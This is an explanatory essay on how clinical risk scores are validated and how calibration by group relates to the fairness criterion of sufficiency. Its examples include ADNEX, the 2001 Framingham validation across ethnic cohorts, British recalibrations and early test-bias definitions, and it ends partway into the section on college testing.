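# Judging clinical risk scores fair by their outcomes: medical validation and the sufficiency criterion

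## What medical validation checks and what sufficiency requires

A clinical risk score is a number that an algorithm assigns to a patient, usually the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event within a stated time. Doctors use these scores to decide who gets an operation, a drug or a further test. Before doctors rely on a score, researchers normally validate it by computing it for patients whose outcomes are known and comparing the scores with those outcomes. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness make a very similar comparison for each group of people, and call its ideal result sufficiency. We need to know what this comparison can establish before we can judge whether a score that passes it in every group is fair.

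The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between a conservative and an advanced operation. Here R is the estimate, Y is the outcome (1 if malignant, 0 if benign) and A is the group a woman belongs to. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, draw separate plots for women before and after menopause, so A could be menopausal status. In arguments about fairness, A is more often race, ethnicity or sex.

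### What a validation study reports

External validation tests a model on patients from a different place, period or setting than the patients its developers used. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues use data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

Discrimination is the ability to rank patients. It is usually measured by the C statistic. Among all possible pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, this is the share in which the woman with the malignant tumour has the higher score. A value of 0.5 means no ability to rank and 1 means perfect ranking; ADNEX reached 0.91. The C statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 0.91 if every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, although even a woman at extreme risk would then appear to need no advanced surgery.

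Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed outcomes, and mean calibration is its crudest form. It compares the observed number of malignant tumours with the expected number, which is the sum of all the predicted probabilities. Dividing observed by expected gives the O:E ratio. For ADNEX, 434 tumours were malignant and about 353 were expected, a ratio of 1.23, so the model underestimated risk on average. Some studies divide expected by observed instead, so underestimation gives a ratio below 1.

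Two further numbers come from a small regression of the outcomes on the score,

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(R),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). For the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 2.25, so that a predicted 20% corresponds to a risk of about 36%. The sign needs checking in each study. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, which examines a hospital score by race, gender and type of insurance, reads a positive intercept as overestimation, the opposite of the convention here.

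The calibration slope is the value of b when the analyst estimates both a and b. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If a = 0 and b = 0.5, for instance, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an observed rate of 75%, and a predicted 10% to an observed 25%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its predictions was about right, although the predictions were too low overall.

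A calibration curve shows what these summaries leave out by plotting the observed proportion of events against the predicted risk. A perfect score follows the diagonal, and the ADNEX curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal. Errors can also be limited to part of the risk range. In *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy*, a study of people with iron deficiency anaemia, the predictions were accurate up to about 17%, but a predicted 30% corresponded to an observed risk of around 20%. This error affected few patients, because about 92% had predictions below 17.5%, and those affected would have counted as very high risk anyway.

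Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, arranged these checks as a ladder of four levels, in which each level implies the ones below it:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.
- Moderate calibration: among patients with a predicted risk of r, a fraction r have the event, whatever r is.
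- Strong calibration: the predicted risk equals the event rate for every combination of predictor values.

A model can meet a weaker level of calibration without meeting a stronger one. A model that gives every patient the overall event rate has perfect mean calibration. Standard fitting methods automatically produce weak calibration on the data used to develop the model. In one of the 2016 paper's simulations, the model ignored the curved effect of a predictor, and its calibration curve was visibly wrong even though its intercept and slope were perfect on the development data.

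The step from moderate to strong calibration matters most for fairness. Another simulation used four predictors with three values each, which makes 81 kinds of patient. The model overestimated the effects of two predictors and underestimated the other two. Its calibration curve still followed the diagonal exactly, because its overestimates and underestimates of risk cancelled out at each predicted value. The 81 kinds of patient, plotted individually, were scattered on both sides of the diagonal. A moderately calibrated model can therefore give whole subgroups the wrong risk.

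Strong calibration, in which predicted risk matches the observed event rate for every kind of patient, would rule that out, but the 2016 paper calls it utopian. In its simulations, even a correctly specified model developed on 10,000 patients and validated on another 10,000 fell short of this standard. It came close only with ten million patients in each set. The paper recommends aiming for moderate calibration instead, and proves that this is enough to keep a model's net benefit (true positives minus weighted false positives) from falling below that of treating everyone or no one.

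Researchers still use this hierarchy of calibration levels, but they have to choose how close to ideal a model must be at each level. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) counts a model as mean-calibrated if its average prediction is within one percentage point of the true average, and as weakly calibrated if the calibration intercept and slope are also within 0.1 of their ideal values. For moderate calibration, the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal must be at most 1.5 percentage points. These limits suit common outcomes. For an event rate of 3%, the study cuts the limits measured in percentage points to less than a third of these values, because a small absolute error is easy to achieve when all the risks are small.

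### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Fairness research uses the same R, Y and A. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, found 63 fairness criteria in 42 studies from 2014 to 2024. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, argues that most group criteria are versions of three. In its notation, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

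- Independence, R ⊥ A: the scores have the same distribution in every group. Women before and after menopause would get high scores equally often, even if cancer were much more common in one group.
- Separation, R ⊥ A | Y: among women with malignant tumours the scores have the same distribution in every group, and likewise among women with benign ones.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R: among women with the same score, malignancy is equally common in every group. Anyone who knows the score learns nothing more about the outcome from the group.

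Doctors can turn the score into a yes-or-no flag by setting a threshold. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours (95%) and 164 of the 460 with benign ones (36%). Separation requires these two percentages to be the same in every group. Of the 578 flagged women, 72% had a malignant tumour, as did 6% of the 316 women who were not flagged. Sufficiency, applied to the flag, requires the 72% and the 6% to be the same in every group, as *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) sets out. Predictive parity requires only that the percentage of flagged women who have a malignant tumour be the same in every group.

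A score can satisfy sufficiency even when the flag made from it does not. Suppose that every flagged patient has a score of 20% or 60%, and that both scores are accurate in both groups. In one group, the two scores are equally common among flagged patients, so 40% of them have the outcome. In the other group, three quarters of flagged patients have the lower score, so 30% have the outcome. Predictive parity fails even though the scores are accurate in both groups. Comparing predictive values at a threshold is therefore a poor substitute for comparing calibration curves.

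Clinical researchers disagree about which criterion to prefer. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues consider predictive values more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity and specificity, because a doctor making a decision knows the score but not yet the outcome. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting the time until an event, favors separation as the more actionable criterion. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), Petersen, Ganz and colleagues reject separation for risk scores, because a score calibrated in each group cannot satisfy it when outcome rates differ between groups.

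### One relabelling for all groups

Sufficiency says nothing about whether the scores are correct as probabilities. Calibration by group adds that requirement:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, because if the outcome rate at score r equals r in every group, it is the same in every group. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, describe calibration by group as ordinary calibration plus a lack of dependence on the group.

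Conversely, a score that satisfies sufficiency but gives wrong probabilities can be corrected so that it is calibrated by group. For each score r, let ℓ(r) be the share of patients with that score in one group who have the outcome. Sufficiency guarantees that ℓ(r) is the same in every group, so the same correction, replacing r with ℓ(r), works for all patients. Patients with a new score of q all had old scores at which the outcome rate was q in their group. In each group, a fraction q of them therefore have the outcome, so the new score is calibrated by group.

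When a score satisfies sufficiency but states the wrong risks, a hospital could correct it with a single conversion table, without knowing any patient's group. When sufficiency fails, the groups have different outcome rates at some score, so no single table can be right for all of them. Correcting the score then takes a separate table for each group, and the doctor must know which one to use.

Medical statisticians recalibrate models, which is a restricted form of this relabelling. Adjusting the intercept corrects the average predicted risk, and adjusting the slope as well corrects the spread of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX in this way, and its calibration curve moved closer to the diagonal. The ranking of patients stayed the same, so discrimination could not improve.

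Sources differ on how close this makes the two conditions. *Classification* calls sufficiency and calibration by group "essentially equivalent". Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, write that they are not equivalent. The textbook's claim is about what a score could become after relabelling, while Pfohl and colleagues are describing the score as it stands. The distinction is worth keeping for clinical purposes because the score is applied to patients as it stands.

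Pfohl and colleagues measure calibration error in two ways. Absolute calibration error is the average squared distance between a calibration curve and the diagonal. Relative calibration error is the average squared distance between one group's curve and the curve for all patients together. If the relative error is zero in every group, the score satisfies sufficiency, even if all the curves lie far from the diagonal.

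### The two vocabularies side by side

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the medical literature's formula for moderate calibration as P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r, where S is the score. *Classification* uses the same formula for calibration. Conditioning on group as well as score turns it into the fairness literature's requirement of calibration within each group.

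| Check in medical validation | Counterpart in fairness research | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The groups' calibration curves coincide | Sufficiency | Same condition |
| Moderate calibration within each group | Calibration by group | Same condition |
| Positive and negative predictive values agree across groups | Sufficiency of the yes-or-no flag | Same condition; positive values alone give predictive parity |
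| Mean calibration within each group | None of the three criteria | Follows from calibration by group; does not imply sufficiency |
| Intercept 0 and slope 1 within each group | None of the three criteria | Follows from calibration by group; can miss a bend in one group's curve |
| C statistics agree across groups | None of the three criteria | Can hold while separation fails |
| Strong calibration | Calibration in every group that the predictors can pick out | Covers A only if the predictors reveal A |

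Van Calster and colleagues' 2016 paper defines strong calibration, the last row of the table, relative to the predictors in the model. It notes that patients with identical predictor values may still have different event rates when grouped by a variable the model lacks. A score that omits race can therefore meet this highest level of calibration and still fail sufficiency for race. *Classification* makes the same point. The best possible score for a given set of predictors is calibrated in any group those predictors can identify, but calibration by group generally fails if the predictors contain no information about group membership.

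Where the predictors do carry such traces, a model often satisfies sufficiency without being constrained to do so. *Classification* describes a standard model trained, with no fairness constraint, to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its calibration curves for White, Black and Asian people were all very close to the diagonal. *Classification* concludes that imposing sufficiency "may not be much of an intervention". A clinical score may therefore pass because ordinary model fitting tends to produce sufficiency. A failure is more informative, since it suggests that the model lacks something that matters more in one group than in another, or that the new patients differ from those used to develop the model.

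### Three scores worked through

Suppose that in each of two groups, only 120 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 20% have the outcome. Sufficiency holds at this score because the actual risk is 12% in both groups, but calibration fails because the score overstates that risk. The relative calibration error is zero, and the absolute error is 0.08 squared, or 0.0064. Replacing 20% with 12% on the score sheet would correct the error. Until that is done, doctors who treat at 15% and above will treat all these patients unnecessarily by their own standard. The error per patient is the same in both groups, but if a score of 20% is twice as common in one group, that group gets twice as much of the unnecessary treatment.

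A different score looks better on the usual summary but is worse for one group. It assigns a 10% risk to half of each group and a 30% risk to the other half. With 1,000 patients in each group, the expected number of events is 50 + 150 = 200 in both.

| | Patients scored 10% | Patients scored 30% | Total events | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (1,000 patients) | 50 events in 500 (10%) | 150 events in 500 (30%) | 200 | 1.00 |
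| Group 2 (1,000 patients) | 100 events in 500 (20%) | 100 events in 500 (20%) | 200 | 1.00 |

Sufficiency fails at both scores, even though mean calibration is perfect in both groups. A study that reported only O:E ratios by group would miss this failure. In group 2 the score is unrelated to the outcome, with a calibration slope of 0 and a C statistic of 0.5, compared with 1 and about 0.66 in group 1. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a signed calibration error can mislead when errors in opposite directions cancel. In group 2 they cancel completely, because the score is 10 percentage points too low for half the patients and 10 points too high for the other half. If doctors treat patients who score 15% or above, the untreated patients who will have the event number 100 in group 2 and 50 in group 1.

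No single relabelling can calibrate both groups' scores, because a score of 10% would have to stay 10% for one group and become 20% for the other. A separate table for group 2 would change both of its scores to 20%. The scores would then be calibrated by group, and everyone in group 2 would have the same score.

A score can satisfy sufficiency even if it assigns every patient the average risk of their own group and ignores everything else about them. If the average is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second, then 10% of patients with a score of 10% have the outcome, as do 30% of those with a score of 30%. The score is calibrated by group, and it satisfies sufficiency trivially, because no score occurs in both groups and there is nothing to compare. But it can't rank patients within a group. With a treatment threshold of 20%, every patient in the second group gets treatment, while even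 the sickest patients in the first do not. The C statistic for all patients together can still look acceptable. With 1,000 patients in each group, it is about 0.66, entirely because the score separates the two groups.

Petersen and colleagues use the group-average score to argue that calibration alone does not make a risk score fair. They add that discrimination should be similar across groups. A validation that reports the C statistic within each group, alongside the calibration curves, would show that the group-average score cannot separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients in the same group.

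### What a finite sample can show

All these conditions concern entire populations, but a validation study has only a sample, and in most samples very few patients share exactly the same predicted risk. Analysts therefore group patients with similar scores, typically into five or ten bins of equal size, or fit a smooth curve.

Binning can hide a failure of sufficiency or create a false difference between groups. A bin wide enough to hold both the 10% and the 30% patients in the table above would show 20% predicted and 20% observed in each group, hiding the failure. In a bin that runs from 10% to 30%, one group's patients may also cluster near 12% and another's near 28%. Their observed rates will then differ widely even if every prediction is right, so analysts should compare each group's observed rate with that group's own average prediction. Smooth curves avoid the bin edges, but their shape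 depends on the smoothing method and they are unstable in small samples.

Van Calster and colleagues' 2016 paper recommends at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it to estimate a calibration intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. A comparison between groups needs those numbers in every group. If 5% of a group's patients have the event, the group needs 4,000 patients to include 200 events. If that group is a tenth of the population, a study that samples everyone in proportion needs 40,000 patients. Many clinical datasets are much smaller. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models for chronic kidney disease on 97 patients, 23 of whom had the disease. The confidence intervals for the calibration error were up to 0.18 wide, and the study treats any subgroup findings as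 exploratory.

Small groups also tend to look worse calibrated than they are. Expected calibration error, a common measure, adds up the absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates across bins. Chance produces gaps even for a perfectly calibrated score, and they are larger when there are fewer patients. Because the measure ignores the sign of each gap, the gaps accumulate instead of cancelling. Petersen and colleagues point out that when a score is equally well calibrated for two groups of different sizes, it will therefore appear worse calibrated for the minority group. They propose a measure that removes most of this bias.

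Two case studies by Petersen and colleagues show how sample size affects these checks. In 4,652 records of young offenders in Catalonia, with a fifth set aside for testing, the uncertainty in small groups made reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. They found clear differences in calibration in national registry data about depression, which covered more than 400,000 people and had at least 2,000 test subjects in each group. They advise reporting a confidence interval for each group separately, with a plot.

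Many studies test for a difference between groups, and "no significant difference" is easily misread as evidence of sufficiency. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a score of 20%, and 15 have the event in one group and 25 in the other. The difference of ten percentage points is not significant at the usual 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 21 points, so the data are consistent both with a score that works equally well in both groups and with one that is badly wrong for at least one of them. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points. Conversely, with 100,000 patients in each group, a difference between 20.0% and 20.5% would be statistically significant but would change almost nobody's treatment.

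Running many tests also makes differences between groups harder to interpret. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) tested several heart transplant risk models for differences in calibration intercept and slope by sex and by race or ethnic group. Three of the 112 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the five or six expected by chance if no differences existed. In one of the three, the model's slope was 0.40 in Black recipients and 0.83 in White recipients. If that gap is real, the model's predictions are far too extreme for Black patients. However, a p-value of 0.017 is weak evidence when it comes from one of 112 tests, and the other 109 results do not prove that the models work equally well in every group.

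To support sufficiency, the confidence interval for the difference between groups must be narrow enough to rule out harmful differences. The analyst decides beforehand how large a difference would be harmless, say two percentage points at the scores where treatment decisions fall, and then checks whether the whole interval lies inside that margin. The margin cannot be derived from the statistics. Petersen and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to decide what size of difference, at what level of certainty, is a problem, and the answer may well differ between a drug with mild side effects and major surgery.

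## The Framingham heart score tested across ethnic groups in 2001

By 1999 researchers on the Framingham Heart Study had spent 50 years tracking the blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking habits of people in one Massachusetts town and recording who later developed heart disease. They used these records to write equations for the risk of coronary heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle. In *Prediction of Coronary Heart Disease Using Risk Factor Categories*, Wilson, D'Agostino and colleagues (1998) published a version that doctors could calculate by adding up points on a score sheet. The participants were white and mostly middle class, so it was uncertain whether a given score meant the same risk for a Black woman or a Japanese American man.

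The uncertainty mattered more in the 1990s, when guideline committees began to tie the intensity of treatment to absolute risk, the probability that a patient will have an event within a stated time. Relative risk, the risk of people with a risk factor divided by the risk of people without it, is enough to show that smoking is dangerous. But a score that estimated everyone's absolute risk at twice its true value would get every relative risk right and still lead doctors to prescribe drugs to many people who did not need them.

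Several European societies had already built the Framingham equations into their guidelines. Yet *How generalizable are coronary risk prediction models?* (1999) pointed out that earlier models relied on Framingham data from three decades before, and that deaths from coronary disease had fallen markedly since. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute convened a workshop in January 1999 to find out whether the equations worked in other American populations. As Grundy, D'Agostino and colleagues, in *Summary of National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Workshop on Cardiovascular Risk*, describe it, the participants wanted to know three things:

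- whether each risk factor had the same relative weight as in Framingham
- whether the equations separated people who would have an event from those who would not as well as a model built on the local data
- whether the same risk factors added up to the same absolute risk.

### Six cohorts and three comparisons

In *Validation of the Framingham coronary heart disease prediction scores*, D'Agostino, Grundy and colleagues (2001) applied the separate Framingham equations for men and women to 23,424 people in six existing studies. They checked the predictions against heart attacks and coronary deaths over five years. For comparison, they also fitted a new model to each study's own data.

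The equations predicted reasonably well for white and Black men and women. They systematically overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Sullivan (2004), in *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models*, a talk by one of the study's investigators, gives these figures for men:

| Men in each study | C statistic, Framingham | C statistic, study's own model | Calibration χ², Framingham | Calibration χ², recalibrated |
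|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities (ARIC), white | 0.75 | 0.76 | 13.8 | – |
| ARIC, Black | 0.67 | 0.70 | 6.2 | – |
| Physicians' Health Study, white | 0.63 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Honolulu Heart Program, Japanese American | 0.72 | 0.74 | 66.0 | 12.0 |
| Puerto Rico Heart Health Program, Hispanic | 0.69 | 0.72 | 142.0 | 10.0 |
| Strong Heart Study, Native American | 0.69 | 0.77 | 10.6 | – |

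Analysts calculate χ² by sorting people into ten groups by predicted risk and adding up the squared gaps between predicted and observed events, scaled by the variation expected from chance. An accurate model scores about 10 and rarely much above 20, so the Honolulu and Puerto Rico figures are far too large to be due to chance. However, χ² does not show whether a model predicts too many events or too few. It also grows with the number of people studied, so although the Puerto Rico figure is about twice the Honolulu one, the error is not necessarily twice as large. Grundy and colleagues give a more useful measure for Honolulu, where the equations overpredicted risk by about 25%, or five predicted events for every four that occurred.

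The C statistic was low among the physicians because of the study's design, not a flaw in the score. The study compared men who had events with men of similar age and smoking habits who did not, which removed two of the strongest predictors from the comparison.

For Black men, the χ² of 6.2 gives no sign of miscalibration, although a small number of events can also keep χ² low. The score was still worse at ranking Black men by risk than at ranking white men in the same study, with C statistics of 0.67 and 0.75. Most of this gap remained when the researchers fitted new models to the ARIC data, which gave C statistics of 0.70 and 0.76, so new weights for the same risk factors would not have closed it.

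The relative weights of the risk factors were mostly similar across the studies. High blood pressure raised risk more in Black participants, especially women, than the Framingham equations predicted. If the equations get the total risk for Black patients about right but underestimate it for those with high blood pressure, they must overestimate it for some of the others. Grundy and colleagues suggested giving blood pressure more weight for Black patients. Among Native Americans, total cholesterol and diabetes mattered more than in Framingham, and low HDL cholesterol (the protective kind) mattered less.

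In the workshop's data, the Framingham equations' worst predictions were for older people, which a comparison by ethnicity alone would not have shown. Cholesterol was a weak predictor in the Cardiovascular Health Study, whose participants were 65 or older, and Grundy and colleagues concluded that the equations did not give accurate risks there.

The choice of outcome mattered too. The workshop also looked at studies that had recorded only deaths. In one, models built on white people underestimated cardiovascular deaths in Black women, and in another, such models overestimated them in Black men. The good result for Black participants in 2001 therefore applies to heart attacks and coronary deaths, and may not hold for all cardiovascular deaths.

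### Recalibration, step by step

D'Agostino and colleagues did not discard the equations where they overestimated risk. They recalibrated them. In the survival model that Sullivan sets out, a person's risk of an event within t years is

risk = 1 − S₀(t)^exp[β₁(X₁ − M₁) + … + βₚ(Xₚ − Mₚ)].

The X values are the person's risk factors, such as cholesterol level, and the M values are the population averages of those factors. Each β is a coefficient that sets how strongly a factor affects risk. S₀(t) is the proportion of people with exactly average risk factors who go t years without an event. For such a person, every difference X − M is zero, so the exponent is 1 and the risk is 1 − S₀(t).

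To recalibrate the model for a new population, the analyst:

1. keeps every β from Framingham
2. replaces the Framingham averages M with the new population's averages
3. replaces S₀(t) with the event-free proportion among people with average risk factors in the new population.

On the workshop's score sheet, a 57-year-old man without diabetes gets 4 points for his age, 3 for a total cholesterol of 250 mg/dL, 1 for an HDL cholesterol of 40 mg/dL, 2 for stage I hypertension and 3 for smoking. His total of 13 points corresponds to a 25% risk of a heart attack or coronary death within ten years.

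The population figures in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose 8% of men with average Framingham risk factors have an event within ten years, so S₀ is 0.92. The exponent for this patient is then 3.45, because 1 − 0.92^3.45 = 25%.

Now suppose the patient belongs to a population in which men smoke less and have lower cholesterol. The average man there has an exponent of 0.8 relative to the Framingham averages, so the patient's exponent relative to the new averages is 3.45/0.8 = 4.31. If 5% of average men in the new population have an event, S₀ is 0.95, and the patient's recalibrated risk is 1 − 0.95^4.31 = 19.8%.

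Both replacements are necessary. With the new S₀ but the old averages, his risk would be calculated as 1 − 0.95^3.45 = 16.2%. That is too low, because the 5% event rate is for men with healthier habits than the Framingham average, and his risk factors differ more from theirs than from those of the average Framingham man.

The change could alter his treatment. The US cholesterol guidelines that Sullivan describes recommended aggressive treatment for a ten-year risk above 20% and a more moderate approach for a risk of 10% to 20%.

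This kind of recalibration multiplies −ln(1 − risk) by the same number for everyone in the population, about 0.77 in this example. A risk of 10% becomes 7.8% and a risk of 50% becomes 41%. As with ADNEX, the ranking and the C statistic stay the same, and so does the relative weight of each risk factor. The Framingham equations would still have ranked Native American men less well than the local model did (a C statistic of 0.69 against 0.77), and would still have given blood pressure too little weight for Black patients.

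After recalibration, the χ² figures fell to 12.0 in Honolulu and 10.0 in Puerto Rico. Part of this improvement was almost automatic, since the researchers had set the baseline from the same men's event rates. The fit across all ten risk groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers had changed only one number and a set of averages. Applying the recalibrated score to a second group of Japanese American men would have been a harder test.

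Later work shows why a second test is useful. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* recalibrated the white-adult version of the Pooled Cohort Equations, a newer American equation, for use in Singapore. In one Singapore cohort, this improved the average and the spread of the predictions across sexes and ethnic groups. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equation predicted risk better than the original, but its predictions were still inaccurate for Chinese men and for Chinese and Malay women.

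### A failure of sufficiency, repaired with the group as an input

In the terms of fairness research, R is the Framingham prediction, Y is a heart attack or coronary death within five years, and A is the ethnic group. The score failed sufficiency because the same prediction corresponded to different event rates in different groups. If the 25% overprediction in Honolulu applied equally at every level of risk, 80 of 1,000 Japanese American men with a predicted risk of 10% would have had an event, compared with about 100 of 1,000 white men with the same prediction.

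No single correction could suit both groups, so D'Agostino and colleagues gave each recalibrated population its own baseline and averages. The recalibrated score therefore uses ethnicity as an input, even though the equation has no coefficient for it. In their 2001 conclusion, they recommended the adjustment for "other ethnic groups" as a technical matter. Whether race should be an input at all was disputed over later models.

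The comparison cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from those of place and period, because each cohort differed from Framingham in all three. The Puerto Rico data came from men examined between 1965 and 1968, and the Honolulu data from men examined between 1980 and 1982. Grundy and colleagues call it "uncertain and disputed" whether the overprediction in Puerto Rico extended to Hispanic people elsewhere in the United States. A doctor in Texas who applied the Puerto Rican baseline to every Hispanic patient might have gone from overestimating their risk to underestimating it.

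European evidence also suggests that ethnicity was not the whole explanation. *Coronary Risk Estimation in Spain Using a Calibrated Framingham Function* reports that the Framingham equations overestimate risk in countries where coronary disease is uncommon, and recommends calibrating them there. The Spanish researchers used the same kind of correction for a difference between countries.

### Transportability and what it leaves out

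D'Agostino and colleagues tested the "validity and transportability" of the equations. A transportable model still predicts accurately when doctors use it on a population other than the one it came from. Asking whether a model is transportable draws attention to the causes of its errors, which the definition of sufficiency does not mention.

The workshop separated two reasons why heart disease might be more common in one population than another. The first is that known risk factors are more common, as hypertension was among Black Americans. This alone does not make a score wrong, because the doctor enters each patient's own blood pressure. The second is a difference in what Grundy and colleagues call the "population baseline absolute risk", the part of the risk that the major risk factors do not explain. They suggest diet, physical activity, social conditions and genes as possible causes.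 This difference does make the score wrong, and recalibration corrects for it without identifying the cause.

Knowing whether the baseline or a coefficient is wrong is more useful than knowing only that sufficiency failed. An analyst can fix a wrong baseline by adjusting one number, but has to change the model to fix a wrong coefficient for blood pressure. Baselines also change over time, so the same equation can pass in one decade and fail in the next.

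But none of the workshop's three questions addressed who would be harmed by the errors. Overestimation exposes people to drugs and side effects that their true risk does not justify, while underestimation leaves people untreated who should have been offered a drug. Grundy and colleagues cite studies in which standard equations underestimated risk for South Asian migrants. A χ² test does not distinguish between the two errors. The errors could also be much larger than in Honolulu. GPnotebook's *Framingham Heart Study*, a reference page for family doctors, cites a review in which the ratio of predicted to observed coronary events ranged from 0.43 in a high-risk population to 2.87 in a lower-risk one.

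The workshop left such judgements aside because its report assigns the choice of risk categories to guideline committees, which have to balance the efficacy, safety and cost of treatment. That division of labour is sensible, but the committees would have needed to know how many people in each group the errors moved across a treatment threshold, which a χ² figure does not show. Summaries of the result also differed in emphasis. The 2001 paper's conclusion begins with the score's good performance among white and Black people, whereas a digest for practising doctors ran the headline *The Framingham scores overestimated the risk for coronary heart disease* and named the Japanese, Hispanic and Native American cohorts.

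### Two British responses

British researchers faced the same problem, but unlike the Americans, they had no cohort study with enough people from ethnic minorities to show how often those groups developed heart disease. In *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, Brindle, May and colleagues (2006), including D'Agostino, therefore recalibrated the Framingham equations for seven ethnic groups using surveys of 8,322 people aged 35 to 54. For each group and sex, they multiplied the rate of new disease in the general population by a prevalence ratio, which is the share of the group already living with the disease divided by the share in the general population. This gave them a baseline for people with the group's average risk factors.

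They published the result as an online calculator called ETHRISK. For a non-smoking 50-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 130 and a cholesterol ratio of 4.2, the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 12.8% if he was of Bangladeshi origin and 5.4% if he was Chinese.

Brindle and colleagues call this a "pragmatic solution". Its weak point is the prevalence ratio, because prevalence depends on how long people survive with a disease as well as on how many develop it. If heart disease killed people sooner in one group, fewer of them would be alive to be surveyed, and the calculator would understate that group's risk. ETHRISK also had no follow-up data for its group baselines, so its adjustment for ethnicity was not checked against outcomes, as the Framingham score had been when the problem was found in 2001.

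*Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales* (2008) describes QRISK2, a new British score that included self-assigned ethnicity as a predictor, along with a measure of neighbourhood deprivation and several medical conditions. Its developers used the records of 2.3 million family-practice patients, who had 140,000 cardiovascular events. In a survival model, a coefficient for ethnicity multiplies a group's hazard by a constant, much as a recalibrated baseline does. But the developers estimated this coefficient from outcomes, jointly with those for the other predictors, so part of what might have looked like an effect of ethnicity could be attributed to deprivation.

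The 2008 study compared QRISK2 with the modified Framingham score that British guidelines recommended, using a treatment threshold of 20% risk over ten years. On the Framingham score, 112,156 patients were above the threshold, but 46,094 of them were below it on QRISK2. Those 46,094 patients had an average observed risk of 16.6%, which was below the threshold, as QRISK2 predicted. Another 11,962 patients were above the threshold only on QRISK2, and their observed risk was 23.3%.

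The developers concluded that QRISK2 was likely to be "more efficient and equitable", whereas the stated aim in 2001 had been transportability, with no mention of efficiency or equity. These figures support "efficient" better than "equitable". They combine all ethnic groups, and about 97% of the patients were white or had no recorded ethnicity, so the averages could look good even if the score were wrong for a small minority. The developers also acknowledged a "home advantage", since they had tested the score on patients similar to those they had built it on.

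Tillin, Hughes and colleagues (2013), in *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*, tested the Framingham and QRISK2 scores on a separate cohort in west London of 1,866 white Europeans, 1,377 South Asians and 578 African Caribbeans. Neither score did consistently well in all three groups. Among African Caribbeans who later had a cardiovascular event, Framingham had classed 24% as high risk and QRISK2 only 10%.

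Those percentages describe the earlier scores of people who went on to have an event. Separation compares groups in this way, but the result does not show that QRISK2 was miscalibrated. If most members of a group have a risk below 20%, even a perfectly calibrated score will put few of them above that threshold, and most of the group's events will happen to people it classed as low risk.

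## How college tests and the COMPAS dispute formalised the criterion

Analysts can compare groups by starting from the score and asking how many people with that score had the event, as D'Agostino and colleagues did with Framingham. They can also start from the event and ask what scores the people who had it received, as in the London study of Framingham and QRISK2. Psychologists who studied college admission tests argued over which comparison to use in the 1970s. Computer scientists resumed the argument after 2016, when journalists examined a score that predicts reoffending.

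### Cleary's regression lines

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by large employers and by universities that received federal money. Critics soon asked whether hiring and admission tests broke the law. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, credit the first quantitative definition of test bias to T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, which ran the SAT admission test. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against a group if its predictions for the group's members were consistently too low, and biased in the group's favour if they were consistently too high. She republished the work in 1968 as a journal article with the same main title.

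The prediction comes from a regression line, which gives the average college grade of students with each SAT score. Suppose the line for all students predicts an average grade of 2.5 for an SAT score of 500, but Black students with that score average 2.3. The test then overpredicts for Black students at that score. For a test to be unbiased, one line must fit every group:

E[Y | R = r, A = a] = E[Y | R = r], for every score r and group a,

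where E means the average. If Y is a yes-or-no outcome, its average is the probability of the event, and this is exactly sufficiency. For grades it is slightly weaker, because two groups could have the same average grade at each score but a different spread around it.

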